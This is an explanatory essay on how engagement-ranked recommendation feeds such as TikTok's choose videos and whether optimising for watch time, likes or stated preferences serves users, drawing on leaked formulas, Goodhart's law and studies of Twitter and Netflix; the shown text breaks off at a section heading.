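# Will recommendation feeds such as TikTok's become more beneficial by optimising for what users want?

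## How a short-video feed chooses what to show next

A recommendation feed is a stream of posts that software selects and orders separately for each user. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) defines this software, a recommender system, as an algorithm that chooses which items to display from a large set. Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's home page depend on recommenders, and on TikTok the recommender is nearly the whole product. TikTok, a short-video app that the Chinese company ByteDance launched in 2016, has more than a billion monthly users. When they open the app, a video is already playing on a page named For You, and they swipe to get another. They do not need to follow anyone or search for anything.

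Early Facebook and Twitter showed people posts from accounts they had chosen to follow, and later also posts that those accounts shared. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Narayanan, 2023) traces the move since then towards feeds that rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning measurable actions such as watching, liking, commenting, sharing, following and continuing to scroll. The volume of posts explains part of this move. When users can't see every post, a feed needs some rule for ordering them, even if it is "newest first". Instagram reported that by 2016, before it introduced ranking, its users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds. *How machine learning powers Facebook's News Feed ranking algorithm* (Facebook engineers, 2021) adds that without ranking, posts from acquaintances who post all the time can bury those from the people a user is closest to.

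### The pipeline

TikTok publishes an outline of how its feed selects videos, and the other large platforms use much the same process. The system first retrieves candidates from the videos that have passed moderation. Making a careful prediction for every video on the platform would take too much computation, so this stage uses a faster, rougher method. Narayanan puts the usual shortlist at a few hundred videos. One technique is the "two-tower" model, which Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, uses, according to Pandaily's *Douyin's Algorithm Transparency Drive* (2025). One neural network turns a user's history into a list of numbers, which works like a position on a map, and another does the same for each video. The system then selects the videos whose positions best match the user's.

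Next, machine-learning models predict what the user would do with each candidate. TikTok's predictions include how likely the user is to like, share, comment on, finish or skip the video, follow its author, mark it "Not interested", or watch for a given length of time. These predictions come mostly from other people's behaviour. If two users have watched many of the same videos, the system treats them as similar and rates a video that held one user's attention as more likely to hold the other's, without anyone having to label it as funny or informative.

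A short-video feed can draw on a very large record of a user's behaviour. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, with videos averaging 20 seconds and half of them skipped, leaves a record of more than half a million videos. Individual predictions are still poor. On most platforms, users engage with a recommended post less than 1% of the time, and on TikTok a little over 5%. Users can tolerate the misses because swiping to the next video takes little effort.

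The system then combines the predictions into one score per video and sorts the videos by score. TikTok then replaces videos that are too similar to their neighbours, such as those using the same sound, and applies fixed rules, such as excluding videos from accounts whose owners are under 16. The order seems to matter at least somewhat to viewers. In *Counting How the Seconds Count*, Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2026) secretly hid a random 30% of the recommended videos from 34 people during one of two ten-minute sessions. Those people rated that session 4.79 out of 7 for engagement, against 5.26 for the unaltered one, although the supply of videos was endless in both. Hiding 5% made no detectable difference in a separate group of 21.

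Finally the user watches, swipes or taps, and that behaviour becomes new training data. Douyin claims that its recommendations can adjust within minutes. Because the system only records reactions to videos it has shown, it also has to show some videos outside a user's known interests to find out whether the user likes them. Engineers call this exploration, and they call showing more of what the user already seems to like exploitation.

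Users give feedback implicitly, through behaviour that the system interprets, such as watching to the end or swiping away after a second, and explicitly, through deliberate signals such as a like or a press of the "Not interested" button. Implicit signals are far more plentiful because every video produces one. YouTube's researchers gave that as their reason in 2016 for training on completed watches, even though the site also had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and surveys.

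### The value formula

A video that a user will probably finish but not like has to compete with one that the user will probably like but not finish. The platform settles such contests with a value formula:

score = sum of (weight × predicted action)

The weight is a number expressing how much the platform values the action. Take two videos, with invented predictions for one user.

| Video | Expected seconds watched | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment |
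|---|---|---|---|
| Argument in a street | 30 | 2% | 5% |
| How to mend a bicycle tyre | 20 | 10% | 1% |

If a second of watching is worth 1 point, a like 20 and a comment 40, the argument video scores 30 + 0.4 + 2 = 32.4 and the tyre video scores 20 + 2 + 0.4 = 22.4, so the argument video plays first. If a like is worth 200 instead, the argument video scores 30 + 4 + 2 = 36 and the tyre video scores 20 + 20 + 0.4 = 40.4, so the tyre video plays first. If a comment is also raised to 400, the argument video leads again, 54 to 44. The user's tastes and the quality of the predictions are the same in all three cases.

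Engagement signals can conflict. In *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations*, Zannettou and colleagues (2023) found that TikTok users were less likely to finish videos from accounts they followed than videos from strangers, yet tended to like more of the videos from accounts they followed. A formula that gives more weight to completion will therefore rank followed accounts lower than one that gives more weight to likes, and it isn't obvious which ranking users would choose.

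### What outsiders know about TikTok's version

In 2021 an employee gave The New York Times an internal document that TikTok's engineers in Beijing had written for nontechnical colleagues. TikTok confirmed that it was authentic. *What Makes TikTok Tick*, an account of the leak from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reproduces the formula:

Plike × Vlike + Pcomment × Vcomment + Eplaytime × Vplaytime + Pplay × Vplay

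The Times did not define the letters, but P is most naturally read as the predicted probability of an action, E as an estimated quantity (here, seconds of play) and V as the value TikTok puts on it. On this reading, the equation is the same weighted sum as above. Gizmodo Australia reported that the engineers called the equation "highly simplified". They also described corrections to it, including a possible boost for creators whose videos the user had watched before, a possible penalty for categories the user had already seen that day, and a penalty for videos whose creators beg for likes. A flowchart put growth in daily active users at the top, with time spent and retention (whether users come back) as its main drivers.

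Douyin disclosed a formula of the same shape in 2025: the predicted probability of an action times the value weight of that action. It counts a long list of actions, including whether a user later returns to a video they saved. The disclosure was not spontaneous. As Feng, in *ByteDance-owned Douyin sheds light on recommendation algorithm amid regulatory pressure*, reported, it came months after China's internet regulator began a campaign against the misuse of algorithms. Neither the leak nor TikTok's public documentation gives the weights. Twitter did publish its formula in 2023, weights included, the first major platform to do so according to Narayanan's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*

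Researchers outside TikTok have tried to infer which signals most affect its recommendations, and their findings conflict. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) used the histories of 347 users who had requested their data from TikTok under European privacy law and donated it. The study counted a video as personalised if it connected to something earlier in the user's history, for example by sharing a hashtag with a video the user had liked. By that test, 30% to 50% of a user's first thousand videos were personalised, and likes and follows were the main factors.

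Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, repeated earlier experiments with automated accounts in January and February 2025 and got a different result. Watching now had the strongest effect, and the effect grew when an account watched a video for longer or more than once. The team gives good reasons not to attribute the difference to TikTok shifting its weights from likes to watch time. TikTok's records suggested that the system might have disregarded some of the automated accounts' likes and follows, the follow button did not seem to work on the website even for ordinary users, and choosing another metric could produce completely different findings.

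Masood and colleagues tested whether a like pulls the feed towards videos similar to the liked one. They collected histories from 100 users, ran 2.65 million videos through an AI model that turns each into a set of numbers, and measured how far apart any two videos were. The videos after a like resembled the liked video less than the videos before it did, the opposite of what such a pull would produce. The ten videos before a like were closer to the liked video by 4.6 units on average, on a scale where two gaming clips were 28 apart and a gaming clip and a concert clip about 58. Shares showed the same pattern.

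This is decent evidence against the common belief that a like redirects the next few videos, but weaker evidence about how much weight the system gives likes. Masood and colleagues suggest that people may press like because a run of similar videos has made them more interested in the subject. The videos before a like would then resemble the liked video more closely, whatever the system did next. The study did not compare these cases with the same user watching the same video and not liking it. TikTok's website also loads videos in batches of roughly 5 to 11, so the system may have chosen some of the "after" videos before the like. A like could still affect the feed over days or weeks.

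The general form of the formula and many of its inputs are public, but the weights are not. It is also unclear whether the weights differ between countries or groups of users, or whether the mobile app behaves like the website, where researchers have done most of their audits. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) built tools to study the app directly, and note in *When 'For You' Isn't For You* that about two thirds of TikTok's traffic comes from mobile devices. TikTok's American business passed to new owners in January 2026, with ByteDance keeping 19.9% according to Techdirt. Masood and colleagues had finished collecting their data before then, so it can't show whether the feed has changed since.

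### Who sets the weights, and which changes survive

Machine learning supplies the predictions, but people set the weights. At Facebook, staff chose them by hand, according to internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen leaked. Staff can't work out from first principles how much a comment should count, so platforms test changes and measure the results.

Companies usually use A/B tests to evaluate changes to the ranking formula. Suppose a team thinks likes deserve more weight. It gives the new formula to a randomly chosen group of users, leaves everyone else on the old one, and compares the two groups on figures such as time spent and the share of users who open the app on a given day. Because users were assigned at random, a large enough difference can be attributed to the formula. The team will probably release the change to everyone if the figures rise and drop it if they fall.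 TikTok has not published its criteria for releasing a change, but its tests probably track time spent and retention, the goals in the leaked flowchart.

In early 2021, Facebook had models, trained on survey answers, that could recognise posts users considered "bad for the world". In a test, the first version suppressed objectionable posts, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook deployed a weaker version.

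A/B tests are good at catching changes that bore people or make them feel bad enough to stay away the next day, but much worse at catching slow effects. If a user decides after six months that the app has done nothing for them, the app has changed many times by then, and nobody can tell which change was responsible. Platforms run a few long tests. In one, Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year, so the results would have been misleading after only a few weeks.

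The companies choose these figures because of how they earn money. Social media platforms are mostly free to use and sell advertisers space between the posts. Extra minutes and return visits make room for more advertisements, and each action a user takes adds to the data that helps match advertisements to people. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, says companies tune feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because those figures represent attention they can sell. Users' satisfaction still matters, since people who hate an app eventually leave it, but it affects revenue mainly through visits and time spent in the feed.

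### Earlier changes of objective

Platforms have changed what their feeds maximise several times, usually after the old measure caused problems. Each measure is a proxy for something the company cares about but cannot measure directly, and creators learn to produce whatever the proxy rewards.

Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them. Uploaders responded with misleading or sexualised thumbnails, which drew clicks from people who then left. YouTube switched to expected watch time, so a click followed by a quick exit counted for little. This was an improvement because watch time is harder to fake than a click. When nearly all of Douyin's videos lasted 15 seconds, it mostly maximised the completion rate, the share of viewers who reached the end. That measure made less sense once long videos arrived, and Douyin now combines many objectives, which it says include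 long-term satisfaction as well as engagement.

Facebook's case is more troubling because the company meant its change to benefit users. In 2018 it rebuilt its feed around "meaningful social interactions", saying it wanted to show people more from friends and family and less from brands and media. It scored posts by a weighted sum of predicted likes, comments, reshares and other reactions, adjusted for how close the user was to the poster. A reshare counted 30 times as much as a like. In 2019 Facebook's staff realised that posts which spread widely were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and content that provoked outrage was gaining reach. In 2020 the company cut the reshare weight to 1.5, but it kept the weight on comments high, and divisive posts reliably attract comments. Narayanan suspects that this fix backfired as the original change had, but concedes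 that outsiders can't be sure without more internal documents.

The formula gave points for comments from friends, which are probably a sign of something people value. It also gave points for comments from furious strangers, and had few ways to distinguish the two.

### Three meanings of "beneficial"

A change to a feed can count as beneficial in three senses. The narrowest is that the user likes the video now. Platforms have plenty of evidence about this, though users may also finish a video out of shock or idle curiosity.

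A more demanding standard is that users are glad they spent the time on the feed when they look back the next morning or a year later. Someone can enjoy every clip in a two-hour session and still wish they had gone to bed. People also return to habits they regret, so retention is only weak evidence that this standard is met, and a company that wants to know has to ask its users.

The broadest standard is that the feed makes the user's life, or society, better. A user can approve of a feed that fails this standard. Narayanan points out that people who consume election misinformation may love it, and a student might sincerely endorse a feed that is ruining their sleep. A/B tests are least able to detect effects on society, because they compare users who got a change with users who didn't, and a change that damages an election affects both groups.

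## Why watch time and likes can miss what people want

Watch time is a reasonable proxy for what people value. People rarely sit through something they find worthless, and a video that thousands of viewers watch to the end usually has some merit. But watch time becomes less reliable when a platform ranks by it. Ranking favours the videos with the highest watch time, and some of those score highly for reasons that have little to do with value.

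### Goodhart's law

Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. It is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Taken literally, that is too strong, because YouTube improved its site in 2012 by switching its target from clicks to watch time.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied the gap between the true goal and the measure, and found that whether Goodhart's law holds depends on how often that gap takes extreme values. Suppose watch time roughly matches the value of most videos to users, but a few videos, such as a street fight or a story that keeps promising an ending, hold people far longer than their value justifies. If the platform drops only the bottom half of videos by watch time, it mostly removes dull ones, and users gain. If it shows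 only the top one in a thousand, it may be choosing mainly street fights and unfinished stories. The paper calls Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation does nothing for the goal, and strong when it does damage. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also describes a benign case, in which extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme values of the gap, so a very high score still usually means a very good item.

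Earlier proofs assumed that the gap between the measure and the goal is unrelated to the goal, which is doubtful for videos. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. When extreme values of both the goal and the gap were rare, dropping it did not change the kind of effect that optimising the measure had. When only the gap had frequent extremes, they could still construct a case of over-optimisation.

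TikTok selects strongly because it picks each video from an enormous supply. That makes the benign case less safe to assume, but the theorems can't show which case applies to TikTok. Finding out would require measuring the gap between what people watch and what they want, which watch time alone doesn't reveal.

### Noise and bias

A proxy for what people want, such as watch time or likes, can be noisy or biased, and more data reduces only the noise. A noisy proxy is right on average, but individual measurements are scattered. If a platform has seen a user press like only six times, it will predict their next like poorly, but its predictions will improve as the likes accumulate. A biased proxy is consistently off in one direction, so more data makes the platform more certain of the wrong answer.

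In the earlier example, a user would watch the street argument for 30 seconds and the bicycle repair for 20. Suppose they would prefer the repair video on reflection. If the platform's estimates of watch time have a typical error of 10 seconds each, the repair video will rank first about 24% of the time by luck. Once the platform has enough data to cut the error to 2 seconds, that will happen only about once in 5,000 times, so the more accurate predictions make the feed worse for this user.

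Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, put both kinds of error into one equation:

predicted behaviour = true value + bias + noise + manipulation by the creator

An item's true value is how the user would value it on reflection, and some behaviours are more biased signals of that value than others. People click on both good and bad videos but mostly like the good ones, so a like is more "value-faithful" than a click. But likes are rarer and so harder to predict, which means a platform shouldn't simply rank by them. If creators don't manipulate anything, the best weight for the user is proportional to value-faithfulness divided by the variance of the prediction. Suppose likes are three times as value-faithful as completed watches but their predictions have six times the variance. Likes should then get half the weight of completed watches. If more data reduces the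 variance to twice that of completed watches, likes should get one and a half times the weight. A platform with more data can therefore give more weight to the rarer, more faithful signals.

Facebook's emoji reactions are an example of what happens when a weight ignores bias. When Facebook introduced them, it gave each one, including the angry face, five times the weight of a thumbs-up. Its staff later found that the weight on anger had increased misinformation, toxicity and low-quality posts. Milli and colleagues applied their rule to about 70 million web links shared on Facebook. By the team's measure, the resulting weights gave users more value than weights that ignored variance. They also reduced misinformation, although the team had not designed them to.

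Bias can affect a whole session as well as a single video. Two hypothetical feeds can illustrate this, with invented numbers for how much better or worse off each video leaves the user, compared with what they would otherwise have been doing.

| | Videos watched | Value of each | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short feed | 4, then the user leaves | +1 | +4 |
| Long feed | 30 | −0.1 | −3 |

If the videos are equally long, a platform that maximises watch time will choose the long feed, which the user watches for more than seven times as long. Each video in it is only slightly worse for the user than going to sleep, but the losses add up. More data would not fix this, because the platform is already right about which feed people watch for longer.

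### A user with two selves

Someone may watch thirty videos even though each one leaves them worse off. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this to eating potato chips at a party. A guest empties the bowl, and the host refills it, assuming the guest wants more. The guest may be delighted, or may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host would probably have been right to refill it.

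Their model turns this into mathematics. Each user has an impulsive self, which reacts to the video just watched, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead. If a video appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective self decides. It also decides whether to open the app at all, and it knows that the impulsive self may take over once the app is open. Four quantities determine what happens:

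- **Value** (v) is what the reflective self gets from a video while it is still interested.
- **Span** (q) is the chance, after each video, that the reflective self still wants more.
- **Moreishness** (p) is the chance that a video makes the impulsive self carry on.
- **The outside option** (W) is what the user could have got from doing something else for the length of a video.

A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self wants to be there. This lasts 1/(1 − q) videos on average, and each one brings a net gain of v − W. In the second, the reflective self has had enough but the impulsive self keeps going, for p/(1 − p) videos on average. The user now gets nothing from the videos and loses W on each. Adding up the phases gives

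expected videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

When videos are more moreish, users watch more of them but get less value. If the net value would be negative, a user's reflective self doesn't open the app, so the user watches no videos and gets no value.

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so the reflective self wants five videos on average. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its videos more moreish and changes nothing else.

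| Moreishness | Expected videos watched | Expected net value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 (five sixths) | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Engagement rises steadily from five videos to ten, then collapses as users who had seemed increasingly enthusiastic delete the app. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey". The most engaging feed leaves users with no net benefit, because if they still had some, the platform could make the feed a little more moreish (harder to stop watching) without driving them away.

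Now suppose the platform had improved its videos instead, leaving moreishness at zero and raising the span from 0.8 to five sixths. Users would watch six videos on average and get a net value of 6. An A/B test would show sessions growing from five videos to six, the same result as for raising moreishness to 0.5, even though improving the videos makes users better off by 1 and raising moreishness makes them worse off by 1.

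The platform in this model has no advertisers and is designed only to make its users happy, but it still goes wrong because it infers what they want from what they do. A browser extension that reordered the feed by the user's past activity would have the same problem, even if its makers meant well. Changing a platform's incentives might therefore be necessary but not sufficient for a better feed.

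### When engagement is a good guide

Moreishness is not always bad, because things that grip people are often also more enjoyable. Kleinberg and colleagues work through a case where the two rise together. If, in the example above, the value of a video is 2 plus its moreishness, the user is best off with a moreishness of about 0.55. They then watch about six videos and get a net value of 6.5. Removing everything gripping from the feed would reduce the net value to 5. But a platform that maximises engagement would raise moreishness to about 0.9, where the user watches between 14 and 15 videos and again gets no net value from them.

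If the feed that maximises engagement isn't the one that is best for the user, it must either be more moreish, meaning that it tempts people more strongly to keep watching, or have a longer span and a lower value, meaning that it takes longer to satisfy them and is worth less to them. The second can happen even when users don't act on impulse. Someone who wants to fix a tap may choose to watch ten padded videos because the answer is in the last, when one short video would have been enough.

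Engagement is a good guide to what users want when no content strongly tempts them to keep watching and all of it is of roughly equal value. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that users then lose little if the platform maximises engagement. The second condition looks hard to meet on TikTok, where a surgeon explaining an operation and a man falling off a trampoline offer viewers very different value.

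How could a platform find out which situation it is in? Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several tests.

A platform could survey users after sessions of different lengths. If moreishness is higher than span, satisfaction will fall as sessions grow beyond a certain length, and if span is higher, satisfaction will eventually rise. A few thousand answers might show the pattern, even if they were far too few to train a ranking system. The platform could also ask people how long they want to spend on the app and compare their answers with how long they do spend. The difference measures moreishness, but it would be a poor target because it would also be zero if nobody opened the app.

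A platform could test for impulsive viewing by suggesting breaks. A break gives users a chance to reflect, so if many leave as soon as they see one, they were probably staying on impulse. The platform could also switch autoplay on and off. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish.

Finally, it could count how many people use the app as well as how long they stay. A change that lengthens sessions but drives some users away is a warning sign. TikTok may already do part of this, since the leaked flowchart put growth in daily active users above time spent. But the check works only if people who would be better off elsewhere stay away. In the model they always do, because the reflective self correctly predicts the session and controls whether to open the app. Measured self-control problems with social media suggest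 that real users don't always stay away, in which case a feed could leave them worse off overall and still keep its audience.

In the example with a moreishness of 0.8, four of the nine videos watched come after the reflective self has had enough, but all nine enter the training data. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) argues that there is a further bias towards fast, emotional reactions, because they are more frequent than considered judgements and more alike from person to person. This makes them easier to predict, so a system trained to predict accurately will learn them best. The argument is plausible, but the paper does not measure how large the effect is.

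### Temptation, and what else the user might be doing

Recommending whatever is most valuable and ignoring what is tempting would not solve this problem, because people may not watch what is recommended. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) gives the example of a co-author's first Netflix DVD, the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia*, which they returned unwatched four months later. They eventually watched it on a 15-hour flight.

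In their model, each item has an enrichment, the value the user really wants from it, and a temptation, its immediate pull. The user picks the option with the highest weighted sum of the two, and the options always include something off the platform. As an invented example, suppose a user gives enrichment a weight of 0.25 and temptation a weight of 0.75, and would otherwise be scrolling through another app.

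| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture | 8 | 3 | 4.25 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 6 | 5.75 |
| Prank clip | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Another app | 2 | 6 | 5 |

If the platform recommends only the lecture, the user goes to the other app and gets 2. If it recommends only the science show, the user watches it and gets 5. If it recommends the show and the prank clip together, the user watches the clip and gets 1. An additional recommendation can do unlimited harm here, whereas in standard theory it can't hurt because the user is free to ignore it. Kleinberg and colleagues found something similar for pages that offer a choice of thumbnails. A longer list gives the reflective self better options, but it is also more likely to include something that tempts the impulsive self.

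The best policy depends on what the user would otherwise be doing. If they would be revising for an exam, which has an enrichment of 9 and a temptation of 2, all three videos would lure them away from something better, so the platform should recommend nothing. A platform that earns money from attention has a reason not to do so.

Anwar and colleagues assume that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate something than when they choose it. If so, a platform can estimate enrichment and temptation separately by comparing ratings with choices. The platform also needs a rough idea of how enriching users' alternatives to it are, which it could get from short surveys. In simulations of 1,000 users, a recommender using this method beat four simpler ones, including one that ranked by clicks and one that ranked by ratings. When the alternatives were worse than the platform's videos, ranking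 by clicks did better than ranking by ratings because it kept people away from the alternatives.

The simulations show that the method works if people behave as the model assumes, but not whether they do. Another trial used real film ratings from the MovieLens website, but the team had to simulate which films users had seen recommended, and treated the ratings as unaffected by temptation. Anwar and colleagues also say that their theory suits YouTube and Netflix, where people choose from a menu, better than social feeds, where seeing an item and consuming it are nearly the same. TikTok's For You page starts the next video without offering a menu, so it fits Kleinberg and colleagues' model better, in which users decide only whether to continue.

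### How creators respond

So far the supply of videos has been fixed, but creators adapt to whatever the ranking formula rewards.

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who can put effort into quality or into tricks that game engagement metrics. On YouTube the trick might be a misleading thumbnail, and on TikTok it might be whatever keeps people watching after they have stopped enjoying themselves. Both quality and tricks increase engagement, but tricks take less effort and make the viewer worse off, while quality makes the viewer better off. Viewers won't watch if they expect to be better off doing something else.

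In the model, the videos with the most tricks also tend to have the most quality, so creators don't divide into honest ones and tricksters. A carefully researched video, for example, may have a screaming face on its thumbnail. Suppose a video made with no effort is worth 1 to the viewer, each unit of quality adds 1 and each unit of tricks takes away 1. A creator can add one unit of tricks to an effortless video without losing the viewer, but has to add a unit of quality to compensate for a second.

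If tricks take no effort and all viewers are alike, ranking by engagement pushes creators to add tricks until the viewer's benefit falls to zero. If the platform picked videos at random, creators would have no reason to invest in tricks or quality, and the viewer would get a benefit of 1 from an effortless video. Ranking by engagement is then worse for users than not ranking at all. This result still holds when tricks take effort, provided that effortless videos are worth watching. If they aren't, viewers get zero benefit under both systems. If viewers differ in how much they mind tricks, either system can be better for them.

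Kleinberg and colleagues reached the same result with a model that had no creators. Neither the platform nor the creators have any reason to give users more benefit than it takes to keep them watching.

Immorlica and colleagues reach two other conclusions that go against common sense. The first is that when tricks take more effort, the average quality of what people watch can fall, because creators still need the tricks to compete and have less effort to spare for quality. They infer that platforms might improve quality by publishing their formulas, which would save creators the work of discovering what is rewarded, though ranking on quality alone does at least as well in the same setting. Publishing a formula is different from changing it to reward tricks less, as TikTok apparently does when it penalises creators who beg for likes. The second conclusion is that a platform can sometimes get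 more engagement by ranking on quality than by ranking on engagement. This requires viewers who vary widely in their tolerance for tricks, because ranking on engagement then leads each creator to aim at one small group, with little to gain from investing in quality. With identical viewers, ranking on engagement produces at least as much engagement as ranking on quality.

The evidence from real platforms is weaker than the theory. Immorlica and colleagues studied tweets from an audit of Twitter in which 1,730 people judged posts from their own feeds. They used a tweet's anger to measure how much it relied on tricks, and its number of likes to measure its quality. Angrier tweets had more likes, but the correlation was weak, at 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. The test is also poor because likes are a form of engagement. If anger attracts likes from people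 who share it, the correlation would appear even if the angry tweets were no better than the others.

Milli and colleagues are less pessimistic about creators. In their model, rival creators put the same effort into manipulation, so the ranking doesn't change and the user is no worse off, although the creators have wasted their time. They reach a different conclusion from Immorlica and colleagues because they treat the value of an item as fixed, whereas Immorlica and colleagues assume that every trick lowers it. Asking viewers to press like takes a second or two of their time. Stretching a 20-second answer to two minutes wastes more of it, and a formula that rewards watch time encourages creators to do this.

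### The case for trusting behaviour

None of this shows that platforms would do better to ignore what people do. Behaviour has large advantages over the alternatives.

The most practical problem with surveys is that they produce far less data than viewing does. Under the formula of Milli and colleagues, a signal that reflects value perfectly but is too scarce to predict deserves little weight, because a feed that relied on it would order videos almost at random. Netflix moved away from star ratings and towards viewing behaviour partly for this reason.

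Behaviour is also harder for users to misreport. Someone who tells a survey that they want documentaries may be describing the person they would like to be, while the forty minutes they then spend on cooking videos show what they chose to watch. Users' considered preferences also may not always deserve priority over what they choose in the moment. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the considered preferences as the user's actual ones, which is an ethical choice as much as a psychological one. A nurse who watches an hour of silly clips after a night shift may have spent the hour well, even if they would be embarrassed to recommend any of the clips.

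Behaviour often does show what users want. If a user swipes away from every football clip within a second and watches every pottery video to the end, their behaviour alone makes their preference clear. Most of what a recommender learns is probably of this kind. The arguments about moreishness apply to choosing between videos that the user would watch anyway, and to deciding when the session should end.

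There is some direct evidence that personalisation makes people better off. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) describes a large field experiment by Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov on Wayfair, an online furniture shop. Personalised rankings gave consumers substantial gains over a list of bestsellers, though the gains were uneven. People usually think before they buy a sofa and have to pay for it, so their choices on Wayfair are better evidence of what they want than a swipe on TikTok.

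The most detailed estimate of what personalisation adds for video comes from Netflix. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) used five weeks of viewing by about 2 million American subscribers, choosing from some 7,000 titles. People tend to watch what Netflix recommends, but Netflix also recommends what they would have watched anyway. To isolate the effect of recommendations, the researchers relied on partly random ones that Netflix makes to learn about viewers' tastes. They built a model of how people choose and checked it against an experiment that changed how prominently certain kinds of title appeared, with about a million users in each of eight groups. The model's predictions of which titles people would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with what they did.

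The team then used the model to estimate how far simpler recommendations would reduce engagement, which they defined as the chance that a subscriber watches something on a given day.

| Replacement for Netflix's current system | Change in engagement |
|---|---|
| The type of algorithm it used about ten years earlier | −4% |
| The most popular titles, the same for everyone | −12% |
| Random titles | −16% |

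Recommending popular titles or using the older algorithm would also have concentrated viewing on fewer titles. The gains from personalisation were largest for moderately popular titles, which appeal strongly to a sizeable minority.

Zielnicki and colleagues also examined why people who were recommended a title on Netflix were so much more likely to watch it than average users who were not. About 51% of the difference would have existed without the recommendation, because Netflix had picked people who were already inclined to watch the title. Another 42% arose because the recommendation had a bigger effect on those people than it would have had on others. The remaining 7% came from the effect that a recommendation has on anyone. This suggests that the system works mostly by matching titles to people, and much less by getting people to watch whatever it shows them.

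That counts against the idea that recommenders merely manipulate people into watching. But the percentages come from simulations, and all but one of the authors worked at Netflix and held a financial stake in it. Unlike TikTok users, Netflix subscribers pay a fee, choose from a menu and can search for a title they already want, which helps explain why Netflix would lose only 16% with random recommendations. A TikTok feed of random videos would probably lose far more of its audience.

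Zielnicki and colleagues expect higher retention to reflect greater consumer welfare, but they decline to put a precise value on it, because the extra viewing could have several causes with different implications for welfare. A subscriber who discovers a film they will remember for years counts as having watched something that day, and so does one who starts another episode at midnight and regrets it in the morning.

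## What users say they want, and how far their answers can be trusted

One way to tell those two subscribers apart is to ask them. What people say they want is their stated preference, and what their behaviour implies they want is their revealed preference. Platforms can learn something by asking because the two don't always match. Some of the best evidence of this comes from Twitter, now X.

### The Twitter audit

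Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Some took part more than once, making 1,730 sessions. Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had picked for them and covered the page so that they couldn't read ahead. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then judged both sets, mixed in random order. Among other things, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one when they used Twitter, answering yes, no or indifferent.

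The chronological list is a useful comparison because people choose whom to follow. If someone follows angry accounts, both the chronological and algorithmic lists will contain angry posts, and any remaining difference comes from the algorithm.

| Algorithm's tweets compared with chronological ones | Difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
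| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Author is hostile to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |

A standard deviation measures how widely ratings spread around their average. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations would mean that a random tweet from the algorithm's list had a higher rating than a random chronological one about 52% of the time. Among political tweets, the chronological one would have the higher rating about 55% of the time.

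Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm's feed. A company that looked only at time spent would conclude that users clearly preferred it, but when asked, users rated it about the same as the alternative overall and worse on politics. Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm to leave readers happier and less angry, because platforms test their changes for retention and cheerful people seemed more likely to return. Readers did feel happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

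The team then built a third feed by sorting each person's twenty or so tweets by that person's own answers and keeping the top ten. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility between political sides than the algorithm's feed, and readers felt better after reading it. But the drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The new feed also contained fewer tweets of any kind from the other side. Ranking by what people say they want may therefore reinforce echo chambers, in which people mostly meet views they already hold.

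This part of the study was exploratory, and the pool of tweets was tiny. Twitter's algorithm had picked about half of them for engagement, so polite tweets from the other side may have been scarce. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The problem also looks fixable. Many tweets tied because there were only three possible answers, and Milli and colleagues tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility instead of at random. That removed much of the hostility without showing people more from their own side.

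### Asking for quality and clicking on something else

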